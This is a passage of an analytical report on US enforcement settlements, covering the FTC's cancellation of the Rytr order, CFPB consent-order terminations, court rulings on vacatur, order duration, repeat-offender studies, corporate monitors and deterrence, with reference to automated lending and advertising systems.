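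The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives the legal reasons for cancelling the Rytr order. Supplying the means of deception can be illegal if the supplier writes the deceptive material itself, if the product is inherently deceptive, or if the supplier knows or has reason to know that customers will use it to deceive. The commissioners concluded that the complaint fitted none of these situations. It did not allege that Rytr knew what happened to the drafts, and it acknowledged that customers could edit them. They also found that the complaint's unfairness claim did not show that harm was likely or seriously weigh the benefits.

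There is a good case that the cancellation corrected a weak complaint. The dissents came ten months before the AI Action Plan, so the commissioners did not invent their objections to suit it. The FTC also had the power to investigate whether reviews had appeared online, and a complaint without a single example is weak support for a 20-year ban.

The commissioners' argument is weakest on what Rytr had reason to know. The heaviest users each asked for more than 3,300 reviews, even if the FTC counted all three versions of each draft separately, and that is hard to explain by honest use. A limit on reviews per subscriber would have restricted those users and left the tool available to everyone else, but the FTC went from a complete ban to no restriction.

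The evidence that the order burdened innovation is also slight. The commissioners reasoned that an order has no benefit if there was no violation, so any burden it imposes is undue, and they did not estimate the burden on Rytr. According to Holyoak, the company had already stopped offering the review function by September 2024, and its other 42 functions could continue. The decision discusses the president's AI policy before it discusses the law. The complaint was probably too weak to justify the ban, but politics seems to have determined which order the FTC re-examined and when.

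Rytr is now in a stronger position than before it settled, because it has a formal FTC decision that the facts alleged were not illegal. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes continued FTC action against companies that make false claims about AI products, including a proposed $18 million judgment against Air AI. These cases and the FTC's new reluctance to order model deletion shift the agency's attention from what a system does to what its seller promises.

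### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's cancellations

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer finance law, cancelled many more orders. *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump's CFPB* (2026), by Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, reports that the bureau ended or modified orders in at least 23 settled cases. These campaign groups oppose the changes, but the bureau's documents confirm the main examples.

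One cancelled order involved software-like screening rules. In 2020 U.S. Bank adopted new criteria for freezing prepaid unemployment benefit cards when it suspected fraud. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that the bank had not given people an adequate way to prove their identity and get their money back. The CFPB's two-page *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) records that U.S. Bank had paid a $15 million penalty, made redress payments and met "certain obligations". It ends the consent order after 21 months and waives any failure to comply, without explaining why.

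On the same day, the bureau ended its 11-month-old order against Apple over disputed credit card transactions. Apple had already paid its $25 million penalty, according to the CFPB's *Apple Inc* page. In these two cases, the public mainly lost future oversight of the companies. Customers of Navy Federal, a credit union accused of charging surprise overdraft fees, could also lose money. Orrick's *CFPB cancels consent order with a federal credit union* (2025) reported that the bureau had ended the duty to refund at least $80.7 million, less than eight months after imposing it. How much customers lose depends on how much Navy Federal had already refunded. Senate Banking Committee staff estimated that consumers lost a total of $225 million from settlements the bureau dropped or withdrew.

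### What judges did with the same requests

Townstone, a mortgage lender in Chicago, settled in November 2024 over remarks on its radio show that allegedly discouraged Black people from applying for loans. It paid $105,000 and accepted five years of duties. In March 2025 the CFPB and Townstone asked the judge to erase the judgment so that the bureau could return the money. The bureau's new leaders said they had found that the bureau sued without evidence of discrimination and targeted the company for its speech.

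In *Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection v. Townstone Financial, Inc* (2025), Judge Franklin Valderrama of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused a request to undo the settlement. He pointed out that the bureau had investigated and sued during President Trump's first term, that both sides had settled voluntarily, and that the alleged conduct affected the public. He held that a new administration's regret was not an extraordinary circumstance. Granting the request, he reasoned, would invite every new administration to undo its predecessors' settlements, which he called "a Pandora's box the Court refuses to open".

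The Justice Department made a more modest request in a group of lending cases. Most concerned redlining, in which a lender avoids neighbourhoods because of the race of the residents. The department argued that the lenders had done enough, but did not disavow the cases.

| Lender | Order entered | Judge's decision | Age of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustmark | October 2021 | Ended, May 2025 | 43 months |
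| Trident | September 2022 | Ended, June 2025 | 33 months |
| Evolve | September 2022 | Ended, May 2025 | 32 months |
| Ameris | October 2023 | Ended, May 2025 | 19 months |
| Patriot | January 2024 | Ended, June 2025 | 17 months |
| ESSA | June 2023 | Refused, July 2025 | 25 months |
| Lakeland | September 2022 | Refused, July 2026 | 46 months |

Neither time under an order nor full payment explains the results. Lakeland had been under its order the longest and Patriot the shortest. Consumer Finance Monitor's *More Early Terminations of Redlining Consent Orders* (2025) reported that Patriot had only promised to finish paying out its loan subsidy fund. Banking Dive reported that when Lakeland's request came up, about 35% of its $12 million fund was unspent, and Judge Claire Cecchi wrote that "a promise to reach substantial compliance in the future is not substantial compliance".

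The clearest difference is that fair housing groups opposed the ESSA and Lakeland requests, as others had opposed Townstone's, and all three failed. Judges granted the early requests before the groups had organised against them. The groups may have chosen to oppose the weakest requests, but they also gave the judges evidence and arguments that neither party had any reason to supply.

The Justice Department argued that ESSA Bank & Trust had met the order's purpose by spending its whole $2.92 million loan fund. In *United States v. ESSA Bank & Trust*, Baylson (2025) replied that both sides had expected the bank to spend the fund, so spending it did not change the facts. ESSA still owed $63,500 for community partnerships and about $110,000 for outreach, and its lawyer could not say whether it would continue the work once the order ended. The judge wrote that consent orders are "not mere policy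 statements" that a new administration can reverse.

Courts are an imperfect safeguard, however. According to the three campaign groups, a judge let the CFPB modify a settlement with a student loan servicer in a way that reduced borrowers' refunds. An agency can also leave a judgment in place but stop enforcing it. In May 2025, in a letter that needed no judge's approval, the bureau told Draper & Kramer, a mortgage company under a five-year ban on home lending, that it would neither monitor nor enforce the court's order.

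### The retreat from claims based on outcomes

Some cancellations followed a change in discrimination policy. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, directed agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as possible and to re-examine existing judgments that rested on it. The CFPB then reported in its *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* (2025) that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement.

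The bureau cited this policy when it ended a 2014 order against Synchrony Bank. The bank had excluded customers from two debt-settlement offers if their accounts had a "Spanish-preferred" marker or an address in Puerto Rico. A computer can apply such a filter without any field for national origin. The CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) records that Synchrony had stopped the practice and provided at least $259 million in redress, so past victims lost little when the order ended. The order rested only partly on disparate impact, but the bureau also ended its terms on deceptive sales of credit card extras.

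The policy matters especially for automated systems because their designers can usually leave race out of the data. Earnest's model, for example, allegedly penalized applicants for their colleges' default rates. Under a disparate-impact claim, an agency can start from the difference in results and ask whether the lender has a good reason for the rule and whether a fairer one would work. If it has to prove intent, it needs evidence that someone chose the rule to disadvantage a group, and a model that learned the pattern from data may leave none.

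Upstart's reviewers looked for fairer models without using anyone's race as an input, although opponents of disparate impact liability argue that it pushes companies to balance results by race even when they have treated everyone alike. The executive order does not repeal any statute or bind states or private plaintiffs, so the main federal loss is agencies' access to companies' data and code before anyone sues.

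### How long should an order last?

FTC consent orders usually last 20 years, and its federal court orders have no end date. John Villafranco, a lawyer who defends companies against the FTC, argued in Bloomberg Law's *The FTC's 20-Year-Consent-Order Policy Is Burdensome and Unfair* (2026) for a limit of five to ten years. He found that 86% of CFPB orders from May 2023 to May 2025 were due to end after five years, and said an FTC order often costs tens of millions of dollars. Old terms can also become absurd, as with a 2004 order that requires AOL to obtain customers' consent by first-class mail.

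His main evidence is a count of repeat cases. From January 2018 to May 2025, the FTC brought at least 21 actions against people or companies already under its orders. Of these, 12 came within the first five years of an order and 17 within the first ten.

The same figures mean that nine cases, or 43%, came after five years, and four, or 19%, came after ten. They leave out how many orders of each age were in force, so they cannot show that the risk of a breach falls with time. The FTC may watch old orders less closely, and long orders may prevent some late breaches. A five-year term would have been too short in two large cases on this subject. Facebook's order would have expired in August 2017, seven months before the Cambridge Analytica story broke. Rite Aid's 2010 data security order would have expired by 2017, and the FTC later accused the company of breaking it since at least that year.

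Villafranco's argument works best for one-off conduct, such as a false advertisement that the company has withdrawn. A model that a company keeps retraining can bring the harm back without anyone intending it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lender retrains its model every three months and each retraining has a 2% chance of restoring an unlawful disparity. The chance of this happening at least once is 33% over five years and 80% over 20. An order that ended after five years would not cover the 60 versions produced over the next 15.

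That supports long testing duties, but not freezing every technical detail for 20 years. A limit on the disparity between groups can apply to any future model, while a ban on a named variable may soon be irrelevant. *FTC Consumer Protection Orders* (Terrell, 2025) summarizes a paper by Villafranco and Andrea deLorimier whose options include a ten-year order with some provisions expiring at different times. An order could also set conditions for early release in advance, such as a run of clean tests on new versions of the model. Judge Baylson noted that some earlier lending orders had allowed early release once the bank had spent its loan fund, and that ESSA's did not.

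### Are orders without findings easier to cancel?

Legally, whether a court or an agency issued the order has mattered more than the lack of an admission. The CFPB and Townstone Financial argued in their *Parties' Joint Brief Responding to Coalition Amicus Brief Opposing Motion to Vacate* (2025) that the judge could safely vacate the judgment because it had decided no question of fact or law, but he refused. The FTC can reopen its own orders whether the company settled or lost.

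In practice, an admission or trial findings would make a cancellation much harder to justify. The FTC only had to reread its own complaint to decide that Rytr had done nothing illegal. If Rytr had admitted knowing that subscribers posted fake reviews, the commissioners could not have relied on the complaint not alleging it. After a trial, they would have had to explain why the evidence no longer supported the result. They could still have argued that the ban was too broad or that circumstances had changed, but not that nobody had ever shown a violation.

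An admission by Navy Federal would not have protected the refunds, since the CFPB could have waived them anyway. A second enforcer offers better protection against such a waiver. After the CFPB withdrew in April 2025 from its joint suit with New York against the money-transfer company MoneyGram, the state continued the case and obtained a $250,000 penalty.

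## What studies of many settlements find

Meta's housing settlement changed how the company's software distributed advertisements, while Rite Aid allegedly kept stopping the wrong shoppers under a federal order. Single cases like these can be picked to suit an argument, so studies that follow several hundred settling companies are helpful. Nobody has published a study that compares settlements with and without admissions for automated decision systems. Most of the best data come from criminal cases, in which companies that settle usually admit the facts.

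### Counting repeat offenders

In November 2011, while Judge Rakoff was considering the Citigroup settlement, the New York Times searched 15 years of SEC cases. It found at least 51 cases, involving 19 Wall Street firms, in which the SEC had concluded that a firm broke an anti-fraud law after agreeing never to do so, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *The SEC's Soft Touch For Repeat Offenders* (2011). One Citigroup subsidiary had settled over the same law five times in eight years.

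The promises failed at those 19 firms, but the count leaves out firms that kept the same promise and firms that never made one. Anti-fraud laws are also so broad that two violations of the same clause may have little in common. Since the SEC settled most of its cases without admissions, many of the 51 repeat violations were probably unproven allegations too.

In October 2021, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that 10% to 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Announces Major Changes to Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies*. She repeated the figure in 2022 and warned companies against treating such settlements as "the cost of doing business", according to Mondaq's *DOJ's Monaco Memo Reverberates in SEC Approach to Recidivism*.

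Her figure is the share of settlements made with repeat offenders, not the share of settling companies that offend again. Suppose 150 of the department's 1,000 settlements are with companies that have settled before. If 150 companies each settled one more time, about 18% of the 850 companies reoffended. If 30 companies each settled five more times, fewer than 4% did.

The department's response suited the second pattern. Its September 2022 policy generally disfavoured repeated leniency agreements with the same company, according to *DOJ Toughens Its Stance on Corporate Criminal Enforcement* (2022), a briefing by the law firm Covington. The policy gave less weight to criminal settlements made at least ten years before the new conduct, and to civil ones made at least five years before it.

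Lund and Sarin (2021), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, examined federal prosecutions of publicly traded companies from 2001 to 2018, most of which ended in settlements. After merging prosecutions over the same misconduct, they had 348 prosecutions of 272 parent companies. Prosecutors had pursued 51 of the companies (18.7%) more than once. Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, used the same registry of cases but left out foreign companies, and her figures imply a rate of about 12%. Leaving them out matters because several foreign banks settled repeatedly, including UBS in 2009, 2011, 2012, 2013 and 2015.

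Repeat offenders paid an average of $256 million, about twice as much as one-time offenders. But their fines were only 0.22% of their assets, compared with 16.84% for one-time offenders. The second average is high mainly because of small companies, since a $5 million fine takes a sixth of the assets of a company that owns $30 million. Fines also took a smaller share of a company's assets for later offences than for the first. These findings fit the idea that large companies can absorb fines as a cost. They don't prove that low fines cause repeat offences, because large companies also attract more attention from prosecutors and have more staff who might break the law, as Lund and Sarin acknowledge.

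In a 2012 settlement, HSBC admitted that it had helped drug cartels launder money and paid $1.9 billion. The year after that agreement expired, the bank settled again over fraud in currency trading, and in 2019 it settled a third time over helping American clients evade taxes. An admission and a record fine did not prevent further cases against HSBC. But years can pass between an offence and a settlement, so some of the later cases may concern conduct from before the admission. PYMNTS's *Antitrust Recidivism* (2026) argues that true reoffending is rare in US antitrust cases and that accounts of repeat cases often mischaracterize them.

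### Why a raw repeat rate misleads

Even a correctly counted reoffending rate is hard to interpret without another rate to compare it with. In this invented example, 15 of 100 companies that settled are caught offending again, compared with 11 of 100 companies convicted at trial.

| Caught again | Settled | Convicted at trial |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 14 of 80 (17.5%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Small companies | 1 of 20 (5%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
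| All companies | 15 of 100 (15%) | 11 of 100 (11%) |

Both large and small companies did better after settling than after a trial. Settlement looks worse when the two groups are combined because most of the settling companies are large, and investigators watch large companies more closely.

Real settlements have a similar skew. Public Citizen found that leniency agreements tend to go to bigger companies, whereas about 70% of the 4,946 companies the federal government prosecuted between 1992 and 2021 had fewer than 50 employees. *Soft on Corporate Crime*, the group's report, concludes that leniency agreements do not prevent repeat offences. A list of large repeat offenders can't establish that without the repeat-offence rate for similar companies that pleaded guilty.

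Another useful comparison is with similar companies that have clean records. If investigators catch 10 of 100 such companies for the first time over the same years, a repeat rate of 15% is only five points higher, and closer attention to companies that have already settled could alone explain the difference.

Closer scrutiny after a settlement can also hide an improvement. If 60 of 100 companies would break the rules without a settlement and investigators would catch a quarter of them, they would record 15 violators. If a settlement cuts the number of violators to 30 but doubles the chance of detection to a half, they would still record 15. This is a particular problem with software, because required model testing, like the testing Earnest agreed to, may uncover disparities that nobody would have found before.

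Political changes also affect the enforcement record. Choi (2020), in *Measuring the Impact of SEC Enforcement Decisions*, counted an average of 8.2 SEC cases a month against public companies and their subsidiaries in 2016, but 3.1 a month from February to December 2017, after the change of administration. Companies that had settled in 2015 would have looked better behaved in 2017 even if nothing about them had changed. To separate the SEC's choices from the amount of misconduct, Choi divided the number of SEC cases by the number of securities class actions that private lawyers filed. The ratio fell from 0.53 to 0.25 and then rebounded in 2018, so the SEC's choices probably caused the drop.

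The underlying difficulty is that the government does not measure corporate crime. *Building Better Compliance*, a reply to Lund and Sarin, reports that there are no routine data on compliance either. Lund and Sarin tried three substitutes: banks' reports of suspicious activity involving insiders, consumer complaints to the CFPB, and whistleblower tips to the SEC. All three rose during the 2010s. But consumers were learning about a new complaints system and whistleblowers about large rewards, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from more misconduct.

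### Convictions, deferred prosecution and monitors

More informative studies compare companies under different kinds of settlement and follow each company over time. Most examine deferred and non-prosecution agreements, in which federal prosecutors hold off on criminal charges if the company meets certain conditions, usually for two or three years. *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) explains that the company typically has to admit responsibility and agree to a statement of facts that prosecutors can use if it breaks the agreement. These agreements therefore let companies avoid a conviction, but usually not an admission.

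Shirley compared 127 such agreements with 85 guilty pleas by US public companies. For each company, she estimated how the yearly probability of misconduct changed after its first settlement, allowing for trends that affected all the companies.

| Type of later misconduct | Change after an agreement | Change after a guilty plea |
|---|---|---|
| Crime charged by federal prosecutors | −14 points | +2 points (could be chance) |
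| Accounting misconduct pursued by the SEC | −8 points | None |
| Violation of federal, state or local regulations | +7 points (weak evidence) | None |
| Serious correction of published accounts | +3 points (could be chance) | +6 points |

Agreements were followed by fewer serious crimes but more regulatory violations. Shirley suggests that the reforms prosecutors write into agreements may explain the fall in crime, since guilty pleas rarely include them.

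That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Every company is in the sample because it committed a crime, so some fall in offending would be expected afterwards. The two groups also committed different offences. Of the 43 foreign bribery cases, 38 ended in agreements, while 30 of the 34 environmental cases ended in pleas. A bribery scheme may last for years while a spill happens once, which would leave bribery cases more room to improve. When Shirley looked only at financial crimes, the probability of another crime fell by 18 percentage points after an agreement and by 21 after a plea. The plea figure rests on very few cases, but agreements no longer showed an advantage.

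A 1992 study of 38 corporations charged with serious antitrust violations between 1928 and 1981 found signs that past guilty verdicts reduced reoffending. The results were not robust, and industry conditions mattered much more than punishment.

Gallo and her colleagues studied outside monitors in 193 agreements between the Justice Department and listed companies from 2001 to 2019. About a third of the agreements required a monitor. While the monitor was there, these companies committed 18% to 25% fewer violations than companies without one, or 8 to 12 fewer per company. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level.

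Prosecutors may have assigned monitors to companies that were already likely to improve, or regulators may have eased off while a monitor was present. Gallo and colleagues tested both possibilities. The result held when they matched companies on the wording of their agreements, and they found no drop in environmental inspections during a monitor's stay. The use of monitors also depended partly on which administration was in office, which had little to do with the company and makes the first explanation less likely. Shirley found no added effect of monitors on repeat federal crimes, but her sample included only 36 agreements with monitors, and such crimes are much rarer than the violations Gallo and colleagues counted.

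The direct cost of monitors was about 2% of a company's net income, and companies with monitors also innovated less, as measured by patents. Monitors who stayed longer or had more experience left more lasting changes in how executives talked about ethics and compliance on investor calls, although talk is an indirect measure of behaviour.

If the same pattern holds for software, Meta's settlement with the states is most at risk once the independent reviewer's checks end. A software correction may outlast a change in staff habits because it keeps working until someone alters it. But a company can remove it quickly, and outsiders might not notice.

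### Why nobody has isolated the admission

None of these studies isolates the effect of a missing admission. Shirley compares companies that were convicted with companies that were not, and Gallo and colleagues compare companies with and without a monitor, most of which had admitted the facts. In *Does Conviction Matter*, Alexander and Arlen address the related claim that avoiding a conviction protects a company's reputation. According to Shirley, they argue that the nature of the crime and the company's response to it matter more than the legal form of the settlement. If so, the lack of an admission may make little difference to reputation either.

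*SEED Findings on the SEC Enforcement Actions against Public Companies* (Carmy-Wiechman and Patti, 2025) draws on a database of SEC actions that goes back to October 2009. In principle, a researcher could test the effect of admissions directly by matching companies that made them to similar companies that did not, then counting later violations.

The obstacle is that there are too few companies. A study would need about 690 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the repeat rate from 15% to 10%. That is more than ten times the 65 organisations that Winship and Robbennolt counted. In fiscal 2025 the SEC brought only 56 actions of any kind against public companies and their subsidiaries.

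There are few settlements over automated decision systems, so a study of many of them may not be possible for many years. Repeated tests of one system, like the paired advertisements that Imana and colleagues bought on Meta's platforms, are more promising because they can produce dozens of measurements from a single company. These tests can show whether a settlement term changed the software, but not whether an admission would have changed it more.

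### Whether other companies take notice

Most of the companies that a settlement is supposed to deter have never faced a case. Some of the clearest evidence on how such companies react comes from China. *The Deterrence Effects of Vicarious Punishments on Corporate Financial Fraud* (Yiu, Xu and Wan, 2014) used a matched sample of 604 observations of Chinese listed companies from 2002 to 2008. It found that companies were less likely to commit fraud after the authorities had caught and punished others in their industry.

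In *Punish One, Teach a Hundred*, D'Acunto, Weber and Xie studied what happened after Chinese authorities punished state-owned companies for fraudulent loan guarantees (a loan guarantee is a promise to repay someone else's debt). Other state-owned companies in the same place cut their guarantees by more than state-owned companies elsewhere and by more than private companies nearby. Knowledge of the punishments doesn't explain the difference, because all the companies could learn about them, and neither does the local economy, because the nearby private companies shared it. The reaction was stronger at companies whose chief executives had more reason to fear for their careers.

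This suggests that seeing a peer punished has a stronger effect than reading about it. An admission mainly adds information, so on this evidence it might matter less to other companies than a sanction on executives like their own. But the Chinese state controls the careers of the people who run its companies, so it is unclear how well the result applies to an American software supplier.

American evidence is more mixed. *Deterrence or Displacement* examined how company insiders traded after the SEC acted against an insider at another company in their industry. They traded more just before earnings announcements, when inside knowledge is especially valuable. Enforcement seems to have moved some of the misconduct rather than ended it. The software equivalent would be a lender that drops a variable after a competitor's settlement and picks up the same pattern from a different variable.

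Recent work on detection is more encouraging. Koon (2026), in *Study: SEC reorganization, scrutiny may reduce corporate risk-taking*, reports that companies under closer watch manipulated their accounts less after the SEC strengthened its regional enforcement offices in 2007. The change raised the chance of getting caught without any new rule on admissions. *When the SEC Watches More Closely, Do Companies Take Fewer Risks?*, a summary of the same research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, adds that these companies also spent less on research and innovated less, especially where managers were more worried about their careers. Some of that lost risk-taking may have been useful, so closer scrutiny has a drawback, as it did with monitors.

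Investors also punish companies before anyone has negotiated an admission. About a quarter of SEC and Justice Department actions over misrepresentation from 1978 to 2015 came in waves within one industry. The first company in a wave lost an average of 19.3% of its share value, relative to the market, on the day its misconduct came to light. That loss gives competitors a reason to behave, whatever the later settlement contains. These waves also complicate studies of peers. A company whose whole industry is under investigation may improve because it expects to be next, not because of a competitor's settlement.

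### Employment cases and lasting change

Studies of employment discrimination can count the people a company hires and promotes, so they don't depend on an agency catching the company again, as studies of repeat offences do. *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (Kalev and Dobbin, 2006) compared how lawsuits and federal compliance reviews affected the share of women and minorities in management. In a compliance review, officials examine how a government contractor hires and promotes people, and can require changes. The reviews had stronger and longer-lasting effects than lawsuits. Kalev and Dobbin argue that this is because reviews change an organisation's routines, while lawsuits only make discrimination more costly.

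This finding supports settlements that change how a company makes decisions over settlements that only impose a payment. It doesn't show whether a company should have to admit anything, because the study compared two kinds of government pressure, not two kinds of settlement.

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, combined federal workforce data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of the employers' practices, including several that often appear in discrimination settlements. Diversity training and diversity ratings for managers did the least to raise the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management. Making particular people responsible for progress, for example through a task force or a dedicated manager, led to the broadest gains. Training also worked better in workplaces that had assigned this responsibility. On this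 evidence, the training in iTutorGroup's decree was probably a weaker term than the report on reapplicants.

The best evidence on whether gains last comes from police forces. Miller and Segal (2012), in *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?*, studied hiring plans that discrimination lawsuits imposed on American law enforcement agencies. They used differences in the timing and outcome of the lawsuits to separate the plans' effect from national trends. The plans raised the Black share of employment by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points. Those gains did not erode in the 15 years after plans ended, although Black employment grew more slowly than in departments whose plans continued.

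That is a much more durable result than Gallo and colleagues found for corporate monitors. One likely reason is that officers hired under a plan stay on the force after it ends, whereas a company has to keep working to maintain its compliance habits. Lending and advertising software is more like compliance habits, since it makes a new decision about each person and the company can retrain it at any time.

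Women made only marginal gains, at the lower ranks, because most of the police plans focused on Black employment. Likewise, Meta's advertising system did much less for job and credit ads, which its settlement did not cover.
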